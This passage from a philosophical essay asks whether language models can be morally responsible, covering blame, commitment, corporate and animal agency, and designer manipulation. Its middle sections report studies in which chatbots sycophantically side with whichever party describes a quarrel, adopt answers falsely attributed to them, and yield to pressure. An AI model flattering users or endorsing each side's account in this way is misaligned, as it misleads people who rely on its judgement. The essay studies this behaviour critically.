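A defender of machines might add that blame exists partly to improve conduct. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist, for whom the good effects of holding people responsible help to justify doing so. Darwall reads him as saying that such effects are the wrong kind of reason. Strawson grants that people believe blame and punishment are useful, but insists that usefulness alone leaves out something vital. Whichever reading is correct, Darwall's point is sound when the question is whether a particular target deserves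 blame. If swearing at a chatbot improved its answers, that would be a reason to swear at it, but it would not show that the chatbot was at fault for its first answer.

So the kinder toast matters mainly as evidence that the chatbot understood the complaint, and the woman could look for better evidence. She might tell it that mentioning her brother's age was cruel too, even though she had said earlier that he is delighted to be turning forty. A chatbot that apologised just as readily would be treating reproaches as instructions. Someone who understands a moral demand can tell a fair complaint from an unfair one, so a chatbot that politely pointed out what she had said about his birthday would show more understanding than one that gave in. Harris could reject even a fair demand, but a machine that resisted an unfair one for a good reason would already show some understanding.

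The next morning, she opens a new conversation with the same model, and nothing from the previous day carries over. The table compares what her complaint achieved.

| What the complaint asks for | In the same conversation | In a new one without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Given | Possible only if she explains again |
| Reasons | Given, though they may not be what led to the joke | It can comment on a transcript, as a stranger could |
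| Better conduct | Towards her brother, and in a new task | No improvement that results from her complaint |
| Remorse | No good evidence | No good evidence |

*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson's work, helps to explain the difference. It argues that when we hold someone answerable, we must consider what he is capable of now as well as what he was capable of when he acted, and we must be ready to listen to his answer. If a man commits a fraud and then develops severe dementia, his victims may be right that he wronged them, but he can no longer answer them. During the conversation about the toast, there is something that can respond to the woman's complaint, and she loses nothing by listening. By the next morning, she would have to describe the offence as well as make the accusation.

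A change made within one conversation therefore counts as an answer, but not as reform. According to Strawson, asking for forgiveness involves rejecting the attitude one showed, at least for the near future. A person with severe amnesia might do this sincerely after insulting a nurse, then insult her again the next day. She could accept his apology as genuine while knowing that it gave her no assurance about how he would treat her later. With the chatbot, it is also unclear whether the apology is sincere.

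A boy who says sorry for hitting his sister may also hit her again, but each reproach has some effect, and after enough of them he stops and starts telling off his friends for hitting. A thousand people could complain to a model about jokes like the one in the toast without changing its weights. A chatbot that keeps notes about its users might not repeat the joke about the woman's brother, but it could still make the same joke about another customer's brother. The model itself changes only if its developer decides to train it on such complaints. The company is then persuaded by the complaints and adjusts the model, which is what Strawson meant by treating something as an object to manage and train.

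Training can coexist with the participant attitude, since parents train their children while also reasoning with them. But a child who has really accepted that she should not mock people's misfortunes will not mock a new friend's, even if nobody has complained. To find out whether the chatbot had accepted a similar principle, the woman would have to see what it wrote for other people's brothers, and whether it still wrote that way a month later.

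## Whether responsibility requires stable moral positions

In 2021, students at Saïd Business School held a debate at the Oxford Union on the motion that AI will never be ethical. It included speeches generated by Megatron, a language model from the chip maker Nvidia trained on English Wikipedia, 63 million news articles and many Reddit discussions. According to the school, the first speech supported the motion. It described AI as a tool, questioned whether anyone was clever enough to make it moral, and recommended having no AI at all. The organisers then asked for a speech against the motion. This one included a claim to have seen first-hand that AI would create something better than the best human beings.

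A human debater may also support a motion one day and oppose it the next without being called a hypocrite, because everyone knows that someone else chose her side. But you can ask her what she really thinks. If she says that AI could be ethical, you will expect this opinion to show in how she votes and in what she says next month. Megatron continued whatever text its users started. It would have produced another speech on request, and nothing made any of the speeches its own opinion. Being assigned a side also doesn't permit a debater to invent evidence. Megatron had not seen anything first-hand, and a human debater who falsely claimed to have done so would be lying.

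In *Will AI ever be ethical?*, Connock and Stephen, who directed the course, write that Megatron formed its own views after this reading, but they also call it "morally agnostic". The second description fits better. When Megatron had to oppose another motion, that data would become the century's most fought-over resource, its speech ended up supporting the motion. We might suspect that a person who failed in this way believed the other side too strongly to argue against it. Megatron may simply have learned from few arguments against the motion.

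### Four kinds of stability

People who complain that chatbots have no stable moral views may mean different things. Suppose Owen thinks parents should not secretly read their teenagers' messages. His view is robust if he gives the same answer whether someone asks about "reading" the messages or "checking" them. It is coherent with his other views if he does not also approve of a neighbour who reads her son's diary, or if he can point to a difference between the cases. It is steadfast if he keeps it when his brother-in-law laughs at him. Owen is committed if, having told his daughter that he will never read her messages, he thinks he owes it to her to keep his word or explain why he did not.

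People can lack much of this stability and still be responsible. If Owen condemns his neighbour and then reads his daughter's messages, we call him a hypocrite, a criticism that treats him as a responsible adult. If he gives in as soon as his brother-in-law laughs, we may blame him for being weak. Someone whose answer to an unfamiliar question depends on the wording has a half-formed opinion, as most of us do about most things. But responsibility does require some stability. If Owen's opinions about privacy changed at random every few minutes, it would be hard to say that anything he did expressed his character.

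Commitment matters more. Owen can be responsible for breaking his word, so responsibility does not require him to keep it. But he must be able to see that what he said on Sunday counts against what he is doing on Wednesday. Otherwise his daughter could not hold him to anything, and asking him to answer for the breach would be pointless. Answerability and accountability therefore seem to require the capacity to be bound by what one has said and done, and a modest amount of robustness. It is less clear how long the capacity must last, since someone who commits a fraud and then develops dementia has still wronged his victims.

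### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes commitment central to his case against responsible machines. His argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
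4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

A thought has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the being that has it. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken. Its reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, which Keshet calls derived intentionality. To explain the first step, he contrasts a deliberate liar, whose lie expresses a commitment to a course of action, with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.

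The title of his paper refers to how a model produces each word. Suppose a user describes a quarrel, and the model has to complete the sentence "You should ... your sister". It might give "forgive" a probability of 60%, "confront" 30% and "avoid" 10%. The program then draws a word at random with these probabilities. Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the three probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum gives the first column of the table.

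| Word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgive | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| confront | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| avoid | 2% | 10% | 19% |

A user who asked a language model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1 might get "forgive" six times and "confront" three times. Keshet is right that this variation is not a series of choices. Randomness makes an act less predictable without making it anyone's own. A man who tosses a coin to decide whether to visit his father is responsible for the result only because he chose to toss the coin.

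However, this point supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests, because a developer can remove the random draw and have the program always pick the most probable word. Whether the model responds to reasons must then depend on the computation before sampling that made "forgive" more probable than "avoid". If "forgive" became more probable because the sister had apologised, the model was at least sensitive to something that people would count as a reason.

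Keshet replies that training teaches a model only statistical regularities in language, and that a model does not learn by generating text and correcting itself because training does not use sampling. The first stage of training does not use sampling, but later stages often do. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a model write eight competing arguments about each moral dilemma and judge them against one another, then trained it to make arguments like the winners more likely. Learning from one's own attempts is not commitment, but Keshet cannot rule out commitment by claiming that models never learn this way.

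Keshet also answers four objections. One, following Daniel Dennett, is that a system is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires is a fruitful way to understand it. Keshet replies that a good way of predicting a system does not make anything meaningful to the system itself. Another objection points to the moral arguments that models produce. He replies that a model does not treat its arguments as binding. It may generate a claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a defense of breaking one in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

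This example is weaker than it looks, because a current model can usually make a fair attempt at reconciling the two answers if a user pastes both into one conversation. It might explain, perhaps, that an emergency can outweigh a promise. But the model will not go back and look for the conflict unless somebody brings the two answers together.

Keshet deals less successfully with functionalism and compatibilism. Functionalists identify mental states by what they do. Keshet replies that matching a human's inputs and outputs is not enough, but many functionalists would agree, because they also care about how a system's internal states affect one another. He would have to show that none of a model's internal states functions as a commitment. Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine their actions, provided that they respond to reasons. Keshet says that statistical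 correlations govern a model's behaviour instead, but a system could be governed by statistical correlations and also respond to reasons, just as a woman's decision to forgive her sister is also a series of events in her brain. His claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality may be correct, but he offers no test that could establish it.

### Wording and the way of asking

Researchers can test more directly how stable a model's verdicts are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose study showed how much the narrator's point of view matters, also varied factors other than point of view. They used 2,939 accounts of quarrels from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked the models about the same unaltered accounts several times to see how often a model's verdict changed.

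| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| Trivial details or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| Hints about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Asked for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moved the instructions to the message that sets up the system | 22.5% |
| Gave no instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, but the way of asking mattered a great deal. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in 9.2% when they received only the story. Some of the 55% may reflect the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into categories, since two human readers agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time. But the drop from 38.2% to 9.2% is too large to explain that way. Most people who confide in a chatbot do not ask it for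 a formal verdict.

One man in the study had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he did not think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models now blamed him, though nothing else in the story had changed.

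Newer models also seem robust to simple rewording. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models after rewording 262 choices, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Doering and Norman, in *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested older systems and found that GPT-3.5 kept its answer only 73% of the time, while GPT-4 always did. Madur's ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but all three studies suggest that sensitivity to wording is no longer the main problem.

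Madur also produced three versions of each of ten other cases, changing a detail such as a person's religion, nationality or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts differed between versions in three of the ten cases when it answered immediately, and in one when it reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts differed in one of the ten cases either way.

### The same quarrel from both sides

A model can be robust to wording and still agree with whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests by Myra Cheng and colleagues, includes one that checks for this by describing the same conflict to a model twice, once from each person's perspective. If the model says the narrator was not at fault both times, it counts as siding with the user. Cheng and colleagues found that models did this in nearly half of the conflicts.

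Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used the test on newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They gave each model 1,000 pairs of stories, both through the public app and through the direct connection that programmers use. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs over the direct connection but in 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT cleared both more often in the app, by 24.2 percentage points.

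These figures may exaggerate the incoherence, because the models could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong. A model that thought nobody was to blame would have had to clear both narrators, which would be coherent. The forum's users had blamed one side in each conflict, but they could be mistaken. However, the restricted choice of answers cannot easily explain why DeepSeek's result nearly halved in the app.

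Klem and Peters also ran every pair three times in the apps. The outcome was the same each time in 91.4% of cases, so random variation was not the main cause. A chatbot may consistently tell a woman that she was right to skip her brother's wedding, and consistently tell her brother that he was right to be furious.

Language may also matter. Klem and Peters cite earlier work that found different levels of sycophancy in Arabic and English. A bilingual family could therefore get different opinions from a chatbot about the same quarrel, depending on which language they used.

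### Pressure and invented answers

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied how eight models responded to pressure on 78 moral dilemmas. The models rated their preference between two options on a scale from 1 to 7. In one experiment, seven of the models each discussed a dilemma with three copies of themselves that argued for assigned positions. The five stronger models generally became more confident in their original answer as long as at least one copy supported it. When all three copies opposed it, the stronger models' probability of repeating that answer ended below 50% in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% of trials for the two weaker models.

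Another experiment tests something closer to commitment. Wang and Koch falsely told each model that it had previously answered with a number it did not prefer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 then favoured that number in 80 to 100% of trials. When the researchers instead said that some people thought the same answer reasonable, these models favoured it in only 29 to 47% of trials. The five other models, most of them newer, adopted the answer falsely attributed to them in 12 to 42% of trials. In a smaller follow-up with four models, the word "your" accounted for most of the effect.

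Wang and Koch then argued for the answer that each model had originally preferred. Seven of the eight models still kept the invented answer in 26 to 47% of the trials in which they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. This resembles commitment in that a supposed earlier answer affects a later one, but a person's word binds her only to what she actually said. If someone forged a promise in her handwriting, she might feel obliged to keep it until she found out, but she could then rightly say that she had never made it.

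### People's moral opinions change too

Human moral judgment is also unstable, even among experts. In an experiment published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. People who read about pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

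In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to take time and think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order and framing. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues found that language also affects people's judgments. Participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

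Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to study whether people notice changes in their own moral opinions. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with statements on a clipboard, for example that the government should be allowed to monitor email. As the participants turned the pages, a hidden flap replaced two of the statements with their opposites, while the ratings stayed the same. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this choice blindness.

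This 69% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 90% in the test with invented answers. Hall and colleagues counted people who missed at least one of two changes, while Wang and Koch counted trials in which a model favoured the invented answer when it judged the case again. The human participants had also given their real answers minutes earlier and could have remembered them, whereas the models had nothing to check the false record against. It may therefore be more reasonable for a model than for a person to trust a false record, though not to let that record determine its current judgement of what is right.

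Order effects are no easier to compare, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of whole cases, while De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the options within a question. None of these studies can show whether people or models are more stable overall. But the human results do show that responsibility cannot require much robustness. Nobody would excuse a philosopher for cheating on her taxes just because the order of two trolley cases swayed her judgment. She has lasting commitments in most of her life, and once she learns about the order effect, she can reconsider her answers and explain which one she now accepts.

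### Who would hold the position

If Owen says that reading his daughter's messages would be wrong, the opinion is clearly his. An opinion from a language model could belong to at least three things: the trained weights, which are the billions of numbers that training fixes, the assistant character, or the individual conversation. The assistant character is the personality that training and instructions produce, with a name such as Claude or ChatGPT. Klem and Peters suggest that "the model" may be too coarse a unit for judging behaviour. In their results, whether DeepSeek sides with its users depends on whether it is used in the app or outside it.

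The weights last longest, but it is odd to attribute an opinion to them, because the same weights can produce speeches for and against a motion, or dialogue for a murderer and a priest. They do contain lasting tendencies, including a tendency to produce one character rather than another, but a tendency to write in a certain way is not yet a commitment.

The character is a better candidate. When people say that Claude is cautious or that ChatGPT flatters them, they usually mean a pattern across many conversations. A character can have values that show in unrelated tasks, which is roughly what attributability requires. However, a company can change the character's instructions overnight, or keep its name while replacing the weights. It would then be unclear whether the character had changed its mind or been replaced.

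Within a conversation, a chatbot can respond to a particular person about a particular remark, which its character in general cannot do. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to be honest about her business plan, and it promises not to flatter her. If it praises a hopeless budget an hour later in the same conversation, she can point to the promise. But the chatbot may also promise to treat her plans the same way next month, when that conversation will be over.

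A record of its past promises could help a chatbot in the way a notebook could help a man with severe amnesia. He might write his promises down, read them every morning and keep them. He is bound by them because he treats them as his own, even though he does not remember making them. But judging by Wang and Koch's experiment, several of the older models would probably also have honoured a forged entry. To be bound by its real promises, a chatbot would need some way to tell them from forged ones and a reason to care about the difference.

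### What one developer wants

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new version of what it calls a constitution for Claude, a document about the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that Claude may adapt its tone to the setting and play other characters, but that its underlying values should stay the same, as an actor's do. It wants Claude to resist attempts to unsettle these values through role-play or persistent pressure. Anthropic does not count arguing a side at a user's request as lying, because it is not a sincere assertion. On this view, a model could give both of Megatron's speeches without being inconsistent, as long as it answered sincerely when someone asked what it thought.

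Anthropic does not want Claude to have a fixed answer to every moral question. It describes ethics as an open field of inquiry and asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility suited to unsettled questions in science. It also asks Claude to take intuitions seriously even when they are hard to fit into a system, and not to commit to a single ethical theory. The exceptions are a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should keep to these even when it cannot immediately answer an argument against them.

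A decent person may sensibly be unsure about euthanasia but certain that she will not help a stranger poison a reservoir, however clever his argument is. Even if she cannot refute it, he is far more likely to be deceiving her than to be right.

The document describes the company's aims and is not evidence that it has achieved them. Klem and Peters combined four tests, which measured whether a model sided with both parties, reassured users, softened criticism or accepted users' version of events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed these behaviours in 63.8% of cases in the app and 45.4% over the direct connection. Some of this may be ordinary tact, but the large difference suggests that how people reach Claude affects more than its tone.

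### Changing one's mind for a reason

A changed verdict can be a sign of good judgment. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that rigid consistency can conflict with sensitivity to context. He recommends judging a system by its "normative integrity", meaning that it stays faithful to deep values such as fairness while its verdicts vary with the circumstances. This is a better standard than rigid consistency, but it works only if we can tell whether a verdict changed because the circumstances did.

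Some of the changed verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study were probably justified. In one of their hints, the narrator admitted that he had reacted this way before. A sensible friend might blame him more after hearing that, because it is evidence about his character. Moving the same instructions from one message to another adds no evidence. So some of the 10.8% of verdicts that changed after hints may reflect good judgment, but the 22.5% that changed after the instructions moved do not.

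Wang and Koch found that models tended to accept views close to their own and resist distant ones, even after allowing for how persuasive the arguments were. They say that closeness to one's own view, ownership of an opinion and the number of its supporters are not evidence. The number of supporters can sometimes be evidence, since three doctors who independently reach the same diagnosis give a patient a reason to believe it. But the three opponents in the experiment were copies of one model defending assigned positions, so their agreement was not evidence.

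A better test would give a model two arguments against its view, equally long and equally confident in tone, with a good reason in only one of them. A model that responded to reasons would change its view only after the argument with the good reason, and could explain what would reverse the change.

A fixed position would not be enough either. A "No dogs" sign never changes, and a bigot may keep his opinions for life because he refuses to listen to anyone. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels, which made it more decisive without improving its judgment. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards, and the trained model also used "must" and "should" more often. But it cleared both sides of a quarrel almost as often as before, in 44.0% of cases compared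 with 45.3%, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

A model can also give stable verdicts for unstable reasons. Madur asked models to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, then compared their answers with reasoning switched off and on. Switching reasoning on changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model, but 9% to 19% of the theories. Some of this was noise, since the named theory sometimes changed when Madur repeated a question under the same settings. Still, consistent verdicts alone don't show that a model has a settled moral position.

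Suppose Owen has promised his daughter not to read her messages, but reads them when he learns that a stranger has been threatening her. He can tell her what he found out, admit that he broke his promise, and agree that his neighbour could do the same for her own son. If he had read them because his brother-in-law laughed at him, he would have no such explanation. Within a conversation, a chatbot can change its advice for a reason like the threat. To explain a broken promise as Owen does, it would also have to recognise a promise it made last month as its own.

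## Corporations, animals and the fact of being designed

A bank can keep a promise long after everyone who made it has retired, because its files preserve the terms and its rules require new employees to honour them. If the bank breaks the promise, a customer can complain without finding the clerk who made it. Yet the bank has never been a child, cannot feel pain and will never lose a parent. If people are right to blame it, a responsible agent can be very unlike a human being. Defenders of machine responsibility often start from this case, and their opponents reply that a bank, unlike a machine, is made up of human beings.

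### How a company can have its own reasons

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the case from his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit as an example of a responsibility gap, a term that writers on machines use for harm that a machine causes and for which no person seems fairly responsible. List thinks companies can create such gaps too. He does not think a gap alone justifies blaming the company, since a hurricane can also do terrible damage for which no person is at fault, and the hurricane isn't to blame either.

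In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the American philosopher Peter French argued that a company can act intentionally because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisational chart, which shows who decides what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. French imagined three executives deciding whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. One might vote for it to please a friend and another to get home early. In French's view, if they follow the proper procedure and the decision fits company policy, Gulf Oil joins for its own reason, such as higher profits, even if none of the executives voted for that reason.

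This shows at most that a company can act for a reason, as a cat does when it stalks a bird. List and Pettit ask for more in *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some companies face choices that matter morally.
2. They can judge their options as right or wrong, and can get the information they need to do so.
3. They control which option they take.
4. Any agent that meets these conditions can be responsible for what it does.
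5. So some companies can be responsible for what they do.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if other people can challenge it with reasons and get a response to them. For example, a passenger can write to a ferry company that it is wrong to sail without checking the doors, and the company can consider her letter, reply and change its procedure.

The argument still requires some shared understanding. Pettit writes in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do* that when I hold you responsible, I assume that you can make value judgments of a kind we share and will understand that I am accusing you of a failure. A company could meet this requirement without sharing our experience if its policies treat drowning as a harm and it applies them sensibly to new cases.

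### A decision that most members oppose

A company's judgment cannot always be just a summary of its members' judgments, as a voting problem called the discursive dilemma shows. Suppose a ferry company's safety committee is considering a warning light that would show the captain when the bow doors are open. Under the rules, the committee must fit the light if there is a serious danger and the light would prevent it, and must not fit it otherwise.

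| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the light prevent it? | Should we fit the light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member follows the rule correctly. But if the committee adopted the majority view in every column, it would agree that the light meets both requirements and still refuse to fit it, which breaks the rule. To stay consistent, it has to overrule a majority on at least one question. It could vote on the two requirements and let the rule decide whether to fit the light. It would then fit the light, although two of its three members oppose this and only Priya thinks the light meets both requirements. Or it could vote only on whether to fit the light. It would then refuse, but if the captain asked which requirement the light had failed, the committee could not name one, because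 a majority thinks the light meets each of them.

A committee that votes on each requirement separately could even fit a light that none of its members wants. This would happen if the company also had to be able to afford the light, and each member thought a different requirement failed. All three would then oppose the light, but every requirement would still pass by two votes to one.

Other procedures have this problem too. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected propositions like these if it counts all members equally and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. This holds even when each member's own views are consistent.

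The dilemma is good evidence that a company's position can differ from what most of its members think, but weaker evidence that the company is responsible for that position. The average of a crowd's guesses at a pig's weight may be a number that nobody guessed, but we don't blame the average if it is wrong. List and Pettit's argument also requires the company to notice conflicts among its judgments and correct them for good reasons. Even if the company is responsible, its managers may be at fault too. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of individuals, but this does not excuse the individuals.

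### List's extension to machines

List's 2021 paper extends the argument to artificial systems. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there. List thinks a brain, a computer or an organised group of people can support such states. He therefore describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, and concludes that if companies can be responsible, so can one existing kind of artificial intelligence.

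That description does not help a chatbot meet the conditions for responsibility. List accepts this, and says that investigators must examine each system to find out whether it can make moral judgments, get the relevant information and control what it does. In 2021 he thought that many systems pursued goals but were still far from being moral agents. Language models have since become able to discuss the morality of almost any choice and to answer objections, so from outside they look much more conversable than the systems he had in mind. Tests of moral competence have yet to settle whether these models actually make the moral judgments that appear in their output.

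List recommends that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can be responsible or a legal representative takes responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring machines to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. This seems right for a drug pump, which a hospital can test without asking whether it is a moral agent.

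### Borrowed understanding

People make up a company, but they only build and operate a machine. List thinks this makes a machine more independent of human beings than a company is. The same difference is the basis for the main objection to his comparison of the two. A ferry company understands drowning only because its employees do, and a machine has no employees to understand things for it.

List answers that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever means. Human members are one means, and a machine would need another. This reply allows for a conversable machine but gives no reason to think that anyone has built one. It also would not satisfy Véliz, who could say that understanding harm requires feeling, which the company's employees supply.

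*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) attributes a similar view to Stephanie Collins. She holds that a responsible agent must be capable of a felt awareness that it will do wrong. A company's members can have this awareness on its behalf, but a machine has nobody to do this. Courtenage objects that people blame and boycott companies even though they know companies are not conscious. But this hardly answers Collins, because a boycott works by worrying managers and shareholders, who are conscious.

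A language model also borrows its understanding from people, but it does so by learning from text written by people who knew, for example, what drowning was. A medical student gets much of her knowledge from other people's writing too, and we credit her with understanding once she can apply it to a new patient. A cookery book records its author's knowledge but cannot adapt a recipe for a guest with diabetes. When a model handles unfamiliar written cases well, it is more like the student than the book. The fact that it acquired this ability from human writers is no reason to deny that it has it.

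A company relies on its members' understanding whenever it makes a decision, whereas a language model borrows understanding from people who are absent when it acts. If a ferry company's directors read a letter from a bereaved father, one of them may wince. As far as anyone knows, a language model has no such reaction. If responsibility requires only that an agent can apply moral concepts, the model's way of borrowing understanding may be the better one, since it works when no human is present. If somebody must feel what is at stake, a company can meet the requirement through its members, but a model cannot meet it through the people whose writing it learned from.

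Suppose the ferry company replaces Priya, Tom and Ruth one by one with language models and keeps the same rules. On List's view, the committee could remain responsible if it still judged and responded as well as before. On Collins's view, it would need at least one member who could feel that the company was about to do wrong. Philosophers are still working on groups that mix humans and AI systems. The agenda for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* begins with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy.

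### Animals that act for moral reasons

Unlike companies, many animals feel pain and fear and become attached to one another, but few people think they deserve blame. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that they can still act morally. He calls a being a moral subject if it sometimes acts for moral reasons, and a moral agent if it is responsible for what it does. He thinks some animals may be moral subjects but not moral agents.

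In 1964 Jules Masserman and colleagues reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys pulled chains to get food. The researchers then set one of the chains to also give another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys began to avoid that chain, and one pulled neither chain for twelve days. It may simply have disliked the other monkey's cries. But if it was distressed *about* the other monkey's suffering, then on Rowlands's view it acted for a moral reason, even though it could not state that reason or ask whether it was a good one. This would not mean that the monkeys that kept pulling that chain deserved blame.

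The argument against responsible machines treats understanding moral demands and responding to them as a single ability. If Rowlands is right, a being can respond to what matters morally without understanding that anyone is demanding anything of it. His account probably doesn't cover a chatbot that softens a letter to a grieving tenant, because he bases an animal's moral motivation on emotions such as sympathy, which the chatbot probably lacks. The chatbot can state the moral reason for what it does, which the monkey cannot do even though it feels sympathy. Because a being can have either capacity without the other, it is a mistake to infer responsibility from one alone.

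### Design as manipulation

Courtenage accepts that companies can be responsible, but thinks that machines cannot because people have designed them. He compares design with what the philosopher Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which one person secretly gives another the desires that suit him and then lets her do as she likes. Suppose a man wants Helen to hurt her cousin. If he blocks all her harmless options, she may still be responsible for the harmful one she picks, provided she really wants it. If he secretly changes her mind so that she cannot even think of sparing her cousin, she will do just what she wants, but Courtenage thinks she will not be responsible. He argues:

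1. A person is not responsible for a choice if somebody else secretly gave her the beliefs and desires behind it.
2. Designers give a machine the beliefs and desires behind its choices.
3. The machine can assess these only by standards that also come from its design.
4. So the machine is not responsible for its choices.

Adding randomness to a machine's decisions does not make it independent of its designers, because they chose to include the randomness. Letting the machine rewrite its own program does not either, because the original design determines which changes it makes. A company also has a design, in its charter and founding policies, but its members bring values from elsewhere and can change the charter. Engineers can change a machine too, but they are not part of the machine in the way that members are part of a company.

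Courtenage tries to preserve the responsibility of companies by claiming that manipulation excuses only if it is total. This is doubtful, because if a hypnotist gave an honest woman a single irresistible urge to steal a watch, most people would excuse the theft, although the rest of her mind was her own. The excuse depends on whether the manipulation produced the act. By that test, a ferry company would have an excuse whenever the rules its founders wrote led directly to a disaster, and few passengers would accept that excuse.

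Courtenage also says that accounts like List's judge a system only by what people can observe, and so cannot allow for hidden manipulation. But List treats behaviour as evidence of agency, not as agency itself. He could add a condition about how a system came to have its goals.

### Whether it matters where values came from

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility depends on a person's history. Harry Frankfurt defended a non-historical account, on which it depends only on what she is like when she acts. She is responsible if she acts on desires she identifies with, however she came to have them. On a historical account, it also matters how she came to be as she is. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, require that she has come to see herself as a fair target of others' resentment and gratitude, which children normally learn to do as they grow up.

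Alfred Mele's example of Ann and Beth shows the difference. Ann has made herself into an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Beth is just as talented but prefers to spend more time on other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly put Ann's values into Beth overnight. The next day Beth works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks about it, wholeheartedly approves. A non-historical account has to treat the two women alike. Mele thinks that Beth's devotion to work is not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to decide what to value.

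This does not obviously count against machines. Beth already had values, and the brainwashers overrode them. A language model starts out as nearly random numbers, so its first training has no values to override or judgment to bypass. In that respect the model is more like an infant than like Beth. Retraining is closer to her case. Suppose a bank has a model that can discuss its values and question its instructions, and over a weekend the bank adjusts it to favour the bank's own loans. If the earlier model had values at all, the new model's preference for these loans is as suspect as Beth's enthusiasm for work.

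### Parents and designers

People get many of their values from their parents, and they can assess those values only with abilities their parents helped to form. If relying on standards that came from others ruled out responsibility, no one would be responsible for anything. List compares designers with parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

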